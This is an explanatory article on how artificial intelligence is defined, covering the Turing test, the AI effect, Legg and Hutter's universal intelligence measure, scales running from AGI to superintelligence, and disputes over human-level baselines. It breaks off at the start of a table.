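# Defining Artificial Intelligence: Human-Level Performance, Superhuman Performance and the Role of Machine Learning

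## What is being defined when people define artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that otherwise require a mind. The phrase is also the usual name for the machines themselves. Four American researchers introduced it in 1955, in a proposal for a summer project on getting computers to use language, form concepts and solve problems. Since then people have applied it to programs that prove theorems, programs that play chess, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. No definition is generally accepted, partly because the phrase has three uses and people shift between them.

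The term "AI" can refer to a field of research, a kind of system or a level of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the first sense, describing AI as the discipline that tries to build artificial animals and, for many of its members, artificial persons. Chess programs, spam filters and chatbots are AI in the second sense. People who ask how many years away AI is have the third sense in mind, since AI systems already exist. Experts use the third sense too. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), they commonly define AI by comparison with human intelligence.

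Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, came out of the field of AI and is the kind of system the field builds, but it could do nothing except play chess. Two people can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether Deep Blue "is AI". The general public understands AI in other ways. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) reports a survey in which 622 people described AI in their own words. Of these, 261 mentioned computers doing things like deciding, learning or thinking, and 155 equated AI with robots.

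### The Dartmouth proposal and Turing's test

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten people. They based it on a conjecture, that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The machines were to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "now" makes this last goal hard to use in a definition, because the problems reserved for humans change as machines improve.

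The Dartmouth proposal is not tied to a particular method. Its seven topics include "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's learned systems, as well as the complexity of calculations and the role of randomness in creative thought. The proposal conjectures that a machine can be made to simulate learning, as one feature of intelligence, but it does not require the machine itself to be built by learning.

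Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, treats the conjecture as the obvious forward-looking definition of AI, meaning one that suggests what researchers ought to work on. A backward-looking definition describes what they have actually done. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, chosen to cover unlike problems, appeal to a funder and set the group apart from Norbert Wiener's rival programme, cybernetics. The seven topics do look unlike one another, but a marketing term can still come to mean something, and researchers have argued over what this one means for seventy years.

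In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) declined to define thinking. He wrote that using the ordinary meaning of the words to settle whether machines can think would require something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

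Turing did not offer the Turing test as a definition of AI, though many people take it for one. The reason depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A *necessary condition* is one a thing must meet to qualify, and a *sufficient condition* is one that is enough by itself. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since other shapes also have four sides. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle but not necessary. A complete definition gives conditions that are necessary and, taken together, sufficient.

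The Turing test supplies only a sufficient condition for thinking, so a machine that fails it might still be thinking. Turing raised this objection himself. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asked whether a machine might similarly do "something which ought to be described as thinking" in a way quite unlike a man's. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not worry us if some machine does play the game well.

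He was just as permissive about method. He wished to allow "every kind of engineering technique", including experimental ones whose results the engineers could not explain. He eventually limited the game to digital computers, to exclude cases such as a person grown from a single cell, but he did not restrict how anyone might program them.

Researchers have put little work into passing the Turing test. *What Is AI?*, the opening section of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, compares AI with aeronautics, where nobody judges an aircraft by whether pigeons mistake it for a pigeon.

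### Words for methods and words for levels

*Machine learning* means building a program by fitting it to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a spam filter this way, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have already labeled as spam or not spam. The programmer starts with a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, then runs a procedure that gradually changes those numbers until the output matches most of the labels. A neural network, the technique behind current chatbots, is a program of this sort in which the numbers are the strengths of connections between many simple units.

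*Symbolic AI* covers programs that work by search, logic, or rules and facts that people have written down. An early example was Logic Theorist, a program that could prove elementary theorems in propositional logic, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented at Dartmouth in 1956. A table in Thomas Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, compares this tradition, in which people formulate the rules and code the knowledge explicitly, with a newer one that stores knowledge across many connection strengths. Russell and Norvig treat machine learning as a subfield of AI that some AI systems use and others do not.

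The remaining terms describe how well an AI performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. *Narrow AI* performs well on one task or a small range of tasks. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, is narrow, even though it uses machine learning. *Human-level AI* is about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though people disagree about which person and which tasks to use for the comparison. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) can handle a wide range of tasks, under most definitions at human level or above. *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains.

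*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) traces terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" to a narrowing of the field's aims. Early researchers wanted to build machines comparable with the human mind, but projects such as the General Problem Solver missed their declared goals, and the mainstream turned to practical problems and single mental functions. For a long time, talk of "thinking machines" was close to taboo. When some researchers returned to the original aim, "AI" no longer meant that, so they needed new terms. These terms imply different criticisms of ordinary AI. "Human-level" suggests that it has not gone far enough, while many who prefer "general" think that it has gone in the wrong direction and that no collection of special-purpose programs would ever add up to a general one.

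### Five kinds of definition and four tests

Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, sorts definitions of AI by how a computer must resemble a person. He describes the computer and the person as agents, each with a history of perceptions (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). Each definition requires the two to match in some of these histories or in the rule that leads from perceptions to actions.

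| Kind | What has to resemble a person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A together | Projects that model the human brain in detail |
| Behaviour | P and A, with any internal states at all | The Turing test |
| Capability | The answers to particular problems | Nils Nilsson's "employment test": the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably |
| Function | The rule from problem to answer, for one mental function at a time | Textbooks with separate chapters on reasoning, planning and learning |
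| Principle | The rule from the agent's whole experience to its whole behaviour | Rationality: the best decision that experience allows |

All five kinds of definition have problems. Definitions by structure and behaviour are too closely tied to human beings. An extraterrestrial might be highly intelligent and still fail the Turing test because it lacked a human upbringing. Definitions by capability require someone to decide which problems call for intelligence, and if all of them do, AI is just another word for computing. Definitions by function have split the field into parts that do not fit back together. Definitions by principle require intelligence to have neat laws, and many researchers doubt that something so untidy does. Wang still favours this kind of definition, including his own, which is based on adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources.

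He also rejects the idea that each kind describes one part of the same thing. He argues that they are different goals, and that progress towards one need not be progress towards another. His clearest example is superintelligence. If intelligence is a set of problems that a system can solve, machines will almost inevitably overtake people, because their set keeps growing while the human one stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may solve more problems than people can, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach.

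To compare definitions, Wang borrows four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 before choosing a definition of probability.

- **Closeness to common usage.** A definition of intelligence that an average person fails is useless. So is one that only a human being could meet, since it makes animal or machine intelligence a contradiction in terms. Ordinary programs for sorting lists or doing sums should stay outside.
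- **Sharp boundaries.** Ideally the definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, without leaning on words as vague as the one in question ("mind", "thinking"). If intelligence comes in degrees, there should be a way to find the degree.
- **Fruitfulness.** The definition should guide work. For someone building a system, that means separating the features of human intelligence worth reproducing from those that do not matter.
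- **Simplicity.** Simple concepts are easier to use.

Hardly any definition fully meets or fails these criteria. The criteria conflict, and people weigh them differently, so the most one can do is rank the available definitions. Some doubt that AI can be defined exactly. Rapaport suspects that AI is a family-resemblance concept, whose members share various overlapping features but no single feature common to all, and he thinks one-sentence definitions are acceptable only for dictionaries and quick overviews. Sloman (1989), in *Is there a definition of AI?*, concluded that any short definition was likely to be "shallow, one-sided, or just wrong". If they are right, an exact definition will do worse on another criterion, most likely closeness to common usage.

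### Why solved problems stop being AI

What people call AI has also changed. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the "AI effect": once a program performs a task without anything like full intelligence, people often stop regarding the task as an AI problem. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (O'Toole, 2024) gives the example of early researchers who worked hard on programs that could factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate, and succeeded so well that the subject left AI and became part of the study of algorithms. O'Toole also traced the sayings about the effect. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a label for problems "we do not yet know how to solve". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter credited Larry Tesler with "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The line in O'Toole's title is usually attributed to John McCarthy, but the earliest attribution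 O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

Techniques do not always lose the label "AI" once they succeed. O'Toole allows that the attitude behind this effect may be obsolete, and Haigh describes the opposite happening. Neural network researchers already had the names "machine learning" and "deep learning" for their work, but they took up the older name "AI" as their systems began to succeed. Haigh attributes this to films and novels, which had made the phrase familiar to everybody.

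One well-known definition has the AI effect built into it. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook and its later edition with Kevin Knight define AI as research into getting computers to "do things at which, at the moment, people are better". By this definition, writing a Go program was AI only until programs could beat the best players. Daily Philosophy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* concludes that AlphaGo would count as AI only in a historical sense. More generally, any superhuman system stops counting as AI for exactly the tasks at which it is superhuman, and a superintelligence, which outdoes people at virtually everything, would hardly count as AI at all.

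Rich and Knight were defining a field of study, and their definition works as a rough guide to where a young field has work left to do. It fails when used to decide which systems count as AI. Marvin Minsky's older definition, on which AI is the science of getting machines to do whatever "would require intelligence if done by men", does not contain the phrase "at the moment", so systems don't stop counting as AI once machines outperform people. But it is too broad. Sloman pointed out that a pocket calculator does sums that would require intelligence in a person. His main complaint about both definitions was that they look at what a machine does and ignore how it does it.

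### Level, method, or neither

Two kinds of definition remain in wide use. One, the *definition by level*, calls software AI because of how well it performs, usually compared with people. *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (2013) gives a blunt version that counts only programs "cleverer than humans". This nearly reverses Rich and Knight's definition, which places AI below human level. The threshold still moves, as in the same paper's example of defining a chess program as one that plays better than the reigning world champion. A program could then qualify under one champion and fail under the next.

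A *definition by method* calls software AI because of how it was built, in practice by machine learning. This definition does not fit easily among Wang's five kinds, which all compare a finished machine with a person. Machine learning describes how the machine was made, and a program can be produced by machine learning and never learn anything again. The definition is appealing after the change of names that Haigh describes, because most of what is now called AI is learned. Russell and Norvig attribute the equating of AI with machine learning to public confusion. Legislators, who need wording that a court can apply, have written their own definitions.

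Each candidate definition claims both that a property is necessary for AI and that it is sufficient, and either claim could be true without the other. If human-level performance is necessary, Logic Theorist was never AI. If it is sufficient, the pocket calculator may be AI, at least for arithmetic. Requiring machine learning would also exclude Logic Theorist, this time because of how it was built. If machine learning is sufficient, fitting a straight line to twenty data points by computer counts as AI.

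In *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes the obvious definition, that a thing is an AI if and only if it is both artificial and intelligent, on a moderate and deliberately vague understanding of each word. He leaves the boundary vague because every attempt to make it precise seems to include or exclude the wrong things. "Intelligent machine" includes humans, since in one standard sense the human body is a machine. "Intelligent computer" also includes them if a computer is anything that carries out computations, but if the word covers only familiar digital devices, it excludes analog or partly biological systems that might deserve the name. Requiring that someone designed the thing would exclude programs that evolve by reproduction and selection. "Intelligent" is also hard to define precisely. On a loose reading, a flywheel is intelligent because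 it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy. A strict reading excludes the rigid rule-following programs of the 1960s to 1980s, which are central examples of what people have called AI.

So he bases the definition on examples, among them ELIZA, Cyc, Deep Blue, AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and he thinks we can easily sort existing systems by how closely they resemble these. That may be optimistic. ELIZA was a 1960s program that picked keywords out of what users typed and turned them into a psychotherapist's questions. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who says that later chatbots that worked from canned scripts in the same way "are not AI". If experts disagree about whether the standard examples are AI, comparing other systems with them will not do much to show which of those systems are AI.

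Schwitzgebel's case is stronger for unfamiliar systems, where he expects less agreement anyway. He observes that general claims about what AI can never do almost always assume something about how it is built, such as that it is digital, and a future system might not be. His definition is simple and close to ordinary usage, and it deliberately gives up sharp boundaries. It also leaves open how much intelligence is enough, and answering that requires a way to measure intelligence in things as different as a flywheel, a chess program and a person.

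## Can one scale of intelligence run from below human level to above it?

A scale that includes a flywheel, a chess program and a person has to measure something other than resemblance to a person. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, defined intelligence without reference to humans, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help achieve goals, such as strength and money. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees.

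Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, considers this one of the best definitions of intelligence. He wrote in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) that a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals to various degrees and in various senses. The definition therefore provides no yes-or-no test of true intelligence, and Sutton thinks people who want one should be disappointed. He made the same point in a 2021 interview with Stephen Hanson, where he also said that cats are really intelligent.

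Sutton adds that a system has a goal if an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room at a steady temperature. The engineer repairing it has to think about the mechanism, and from that point of view it has no goal. Whether a thermostat has any intelligence therefore depends partly on the observer, which makes the definition awkward to use as a scale.

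Saying that intelligence comes in degrees also does not imply that all intelligences fit on one scale, and McCarthy did not claim that they do. Asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to the human kind, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also denied that intelligence is a single thing. In his view it involves many mechanisms, and researchers had given computers only some of them, so a program might have abilities that children develop only as teenagers while lacking some that two-year-olds have. For example, repeating back a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities in children, but any computer can do it.

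### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Putting intelligence on a single scale requires combining all these abilities into one number. Legg and Hutter (2006) proposed a way to do this in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

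An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, a longer treatment, give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The score of an agent is

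Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The rule may involve chance.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, a rule that fixes the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
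- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
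- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58. The weighting makes simple patterns common, so an agent that expects them will do well. An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty, however, since one with an enormously complicated structure could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

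The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation scores higher, since almost every environment contains some regularity it can exploit. Remembering two steps instead of one raises the score again, because the agent can then master a game that gives rewards only for alternating between two actions. Looking ahead also raises the score. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. Only an agent that plans will reliably climb.

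Deep Blue scores below even the agent with the one-step table. It excels at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter think this ranking is right because they want to measure general ability. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every environment it might be in, gives each the weight described above, updates those weights based on what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

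Legg and Hutter's scale runs from very stupid to as intelligent as possible, but nobody knows where people fall on it. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with people.

No one can calculate a score either. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so finding it requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would keep running, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Even if K were known, the sum would have infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. A test using that measure would estimate the score from a finite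 sample of environments.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A quantity can be well defined even if it is hard to measure, so incomputability is a smaller problem than it looks. The choice of reference machine is a more serious one. In a toy world with two environments and two agents, suppose the shortest descriptions of the environments on one reference machine are 2 bits and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

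| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score if the complexities are 2 and 5 bits | Score if they are 5 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 ≈ 0.23 | 0.028 + 0.025 ≈ 0.05 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.100 + 0.028 ≈ 0.13 | 0.013 + 0.225 ≈ 0.24 |

A is clearly the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B is on the second, even though neither agent has changed and each earns the same as before.

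Legg and Hutter knew about this. Their defence starts from a theorem that changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. They say this number is small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so even small shifts matter. The toy example needed a shift of only 3 bits each way, and an imitation program of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 followed by thirty zeros.

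In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how heavily scores on the Legg-Hutter measure depend on the choice of reference machine. They proved that for any agent whose rule a computer can follow, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, built around one machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. To favour a particular agent, they chose a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that reward that agent's habits and punish any departure from them. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

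Defenders can reply that such machines have a particular agent's habits built into them and that nobody would choose one in good faith. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for instance by restricting its number of states and symbols. They expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for agents that cope with a wide range of environments, though it could matter a good deal for agents simpler than the machine. This seems a fair answer to the extreme cases, but it helps less in comparing two capable agents that are good at different things, which is the comparison one would most like to settle. Someone must also decide how to measure a machine's simplicity, which brings back the original problem of choosing a reference machine.

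Defenders of Legg and Hutter's definition can also say that a definition need not provide a practical test. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though no one can check a sequence for every pattern. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that their measure can't be computed, but not to the objection that it depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine changes the length of descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, which doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random but can affect which of two agents is rated more intelligent.

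### Putting AGI and superintelligence on the scale

Discussions of superintelligence usually assume a scale of intelligence and use human abilities to mark points on it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". He described a machine rising from far below the "human baseline" to that level, then to the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally to "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that.

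Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, connect this picture to the Legg–Hutter score. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Legg and Hutter are both among them. They describe a continuum with three marks on it:

- **AGI** is at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives.
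- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks that people care about. AlphaGo is not an ASI, since it is superhuman in one domain only.
- **Universal AI** is AIXI, the theoretical end of the line, which real systems can approach but never reach.

Genewein and colleagues set an unusually high bar for ASI. It should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could win any contest by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Fixing a date also keeps the standard from shifting as better tools make people more capable. A system that matched human experts across the board without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI, and they see no need for a finer division.

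The paper states that it does not use the Legg–Hutter score literally. It uses the score as a reason to think that intelligence is a continuum with plenty of room above the human level, and to avoid drawing exact thresholds, so long as AGI and ASI are far apart. But it defines both by human performance, without a mathematical measure, and no one has found where human performance lies on the Legg–Hutter scale. It is reasonable to believe that systems further above human performance would also score higher on that scale, since a system that beat whole research fields at nearly everything would presumably do well across a wide range of environments. However, this doesn't follow from the Legg–Hutter formula.

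Genewein and colleagues also concede that the choice of reference machine may be more than a "theoretical nuisance" in practice, and that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for our world. As one remedy, they mention counting only tasks of present or future human interest. That would make the scale far more relevant, but it would reintroduce people into a definition that was attractive because it left them out.

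A ranking of finished models could differ from a ranking of the procedures that train them. AIXI is a learning procedure, so Genewein and colleagues think the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a language model, scored on everything it does over its lifetime. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against any single scale

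Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, want to abandon the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI must pass through a humanlike stage as it advances. They call the standard of human-level intelligence "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled".

The human-level standard shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it, as they did with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to add up strengths and weaknesses. Suppose someone divided all mental work into types of task, weighted each type, and combined a system's scores, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at anything important. The result might be 3.56, but another scoring method, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. The standard is also unprincipled because it favours what humans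 happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but no one uses them as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so they would also object to a scale that did not use humans as the standard. Making out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take a great deal of sophisticated processing, but they see no reason to treat these as amounts of the same thing. Leaving vision out would exclude much of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. IQ tests do not solve the problem, because language models can score above the human average on them, and no sensible person concludes that these models have reached human-level general intelligence. The tests may track some broader ability in people, but that does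 not show that they track it in AI systems.

They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional blunders that hardly any person would make. If an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, they think this shows a blind spot, like those people have with optical illusions, but proves nothing about its overall intelligence. Likewise, one brilliant result does not show that a system is brilliant at other things.

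Of the three charges, only vagueness holds. The shifting standard is the easiest to answer, because a scale with a fixed list of tasks and a dated human comparison does not move, and Genewein and colleagues more or less provide one. An unprincipled scale can also still be useful. The Celsius scale is tied to the behaviour of water for no deep reason and works well. But Celsius and Fahrenheit always give the same order when two rooms are ranked by warmth, whereas different weightings of mental tasks can produce different orders when two systems are ranked by intelligence. The arbitrary choice of weighting therefore affects the order and not only the units.

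The choice of weighting affects which agent ranks higher only when each agent does better than the other in some environment. If toy agent A had earned 0.95 in the second environment instead of 0.1, it would have beaten B in both and ranked higher under any weighting. With the original rewards, A leads if the first environment carries more than about 62 per cent of the total weight, and otherwise B does.

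Strictly speaking, almost every real comparison is mixed. Bats beat us at interpreting sonar, and calculators beat us at sums. No agent wins in every computable environment, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice and punishes the other. But some comparisons are much more mixed than others. If a system beat people by the same margin in 99 areas and lost by that margin in one, people would rank first only if that one area carried more than half of the total weight. Few people would accept such a weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede something similar about the opposite case when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

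A single scale of intelligence works reasonably well at its extremes, one of which is Bostrom's superintelligence. His definition requires a large lead in virtually every domain of interest, and a system with such a lead would rank above humans under any sensible weighting. One still has to say which domains are "of interest", but not how much each counts. The scale fails in between, for systems with uneven abilities, including current ones. For these systems, "exactly as intelligent as a person" has hardly any clear meaning. A system might go from plainly below us to plainly above us without ever being level with us, and for a long time in between, whether it was more intelligent than a person would depend on which tasks one cared about.

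How well one number can represent intelligence depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that collapsing abilities into one number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that they are weakly correlated. If abilities were strongly correlated across AI systems, one number would lose much less, and most reasonable weightings would give similar results. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which combines the results of different models on different tests to extrapolate capabilities. How much the resulting figure means depends on the same correlations, which could change when researchers start building systems in a new way.

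Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is an ordering to put on the vertical axis of the graph, but even a perfect ordering would not be enough to measure how fast it grows. If we know only that C is more intelligent than B and B more than A, we can number them 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 100, and the same history will look like steady progress or an explosion. Claims about the speed of growth need a unit, such as time saved or problems solved, and the conclusion will be about that unit.

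The two philosophers also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us, which would make a true superintelligence unlikely. This prediction does not follow from the rest of their argument, because even if abilities have many dimensions, a machine could overtake us on all the ones we care about.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also distrust the human yardstick, and in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* they propose measuring something else. They deny that people have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary software beats him easily. They argue that he is good only by human standards, which are low in chess, and that we think we are general because we don't notice the things we can't do. Demis Hassabis,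 the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that with what we do have, we can solve only a small fraction of possible problems.

They want researchers to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how long a system takes to learn new skills, because they think trying to keep up with an ever-growing list of benchmarks is hopeless.

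They say that human baselines have little to do with the route to superhuman ability, and their measure makes no reference to people, but their definition includes the phrase "exceed humans". It also limits the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", a word they leave for others to define. The weighting problem also returns, because one system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, while another does the reverse. Someone must also decide whether "quickly" means in few hours, from few examples or with little computing power. Speed of learning therefore does not place all systems on a single scale, though it may well be a better measure than a stock of skills.

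They reject the Legg–Hutter definition as unfeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those theorems average over all problems equally, which Legg and Hutter deliberately avoid doing. A scale can also be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it.

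### How wide is the human range?

Human level is a range, from beginners to champions, and the wider it is, the longer an improving AI might take to cross it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, an AI that improved steadily could go from worse than nearly everyone to better than everyone almost at once.

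AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, looked at how long programs took to move through the range of human skill in particular tasks. Getting from beginner level to superhuman play took about half a century in chess, nearly forty years in English draughts and more than thirty in Go. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to top professional level. In image classification, they took only about three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Systems that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

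In most of these tasks, the range of human ability was wide, and for decades programs were better than some people and worse than others. In 1980, for example, whether a chess program was at human level depended on which human it was compared with.

However, the figures measure time, which depends on effort and hardware as well as on distance. The pace can also be uneven. Programs had been playing Go for decades when McCarthy wrote, in November 2007, that they were "very bad players", and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nine years later. Much of the improvement came at the end, when the methods changed and a large company took an interest. The measured time is also longer if counting starts from someone who has just learned the rules rather than from a club player. Each figure covers a single task with a recognised way of keeping score. Yudkowsky's claim is about general intelligence, and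 testing it in the same way would require an agreed general scale, which nobody has.

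## What counts as human-level AI, and have today's systems reached it?

Calling an AI system human-level means comparing it with some group of people, on some set of tasks, under some conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves all of these choices implicit. The best systems of late 2026 are at human level under some choices and below it under others, so people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI has reached human level.

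### Which people, which tasks and what conditions

Most adults cannot program, so software that writes a few correct lines of code is better at programming than the median adult. Beating the median programmer is much harder. Comparing a model with a particular group also requires test results from that group, which may not exist. For example, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a study of human baselines, draws on ReliabilityBench, a test that 189 residents of the United States and Britain had taken. The data contain nothing about the participants themselves, so nobody can use them to compare a model with graduates or people over sixty.

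Definitions of human-level AI usually start by leaving out physical tasks. The conditions of the comparison are harder to settle, because both people and machines do better with tools. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who has none, because the assisted driver is the realistic alternative.

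The software around a machine matters just as much. A language model usually works inside a harness, which passes it instructions and connects it to tools and memory. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a system to work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on this test with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

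*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the same model counts as more or less intelligent when its harness changes, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

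A tester who allows several attempts can count the best one, the average, or only an unbroken run of successes. Solving a very hard problem once in ten attempts shows real ability, but accounting requires more reliability than getting nine sums out of ten right.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The examples in their table date from 2023.

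| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
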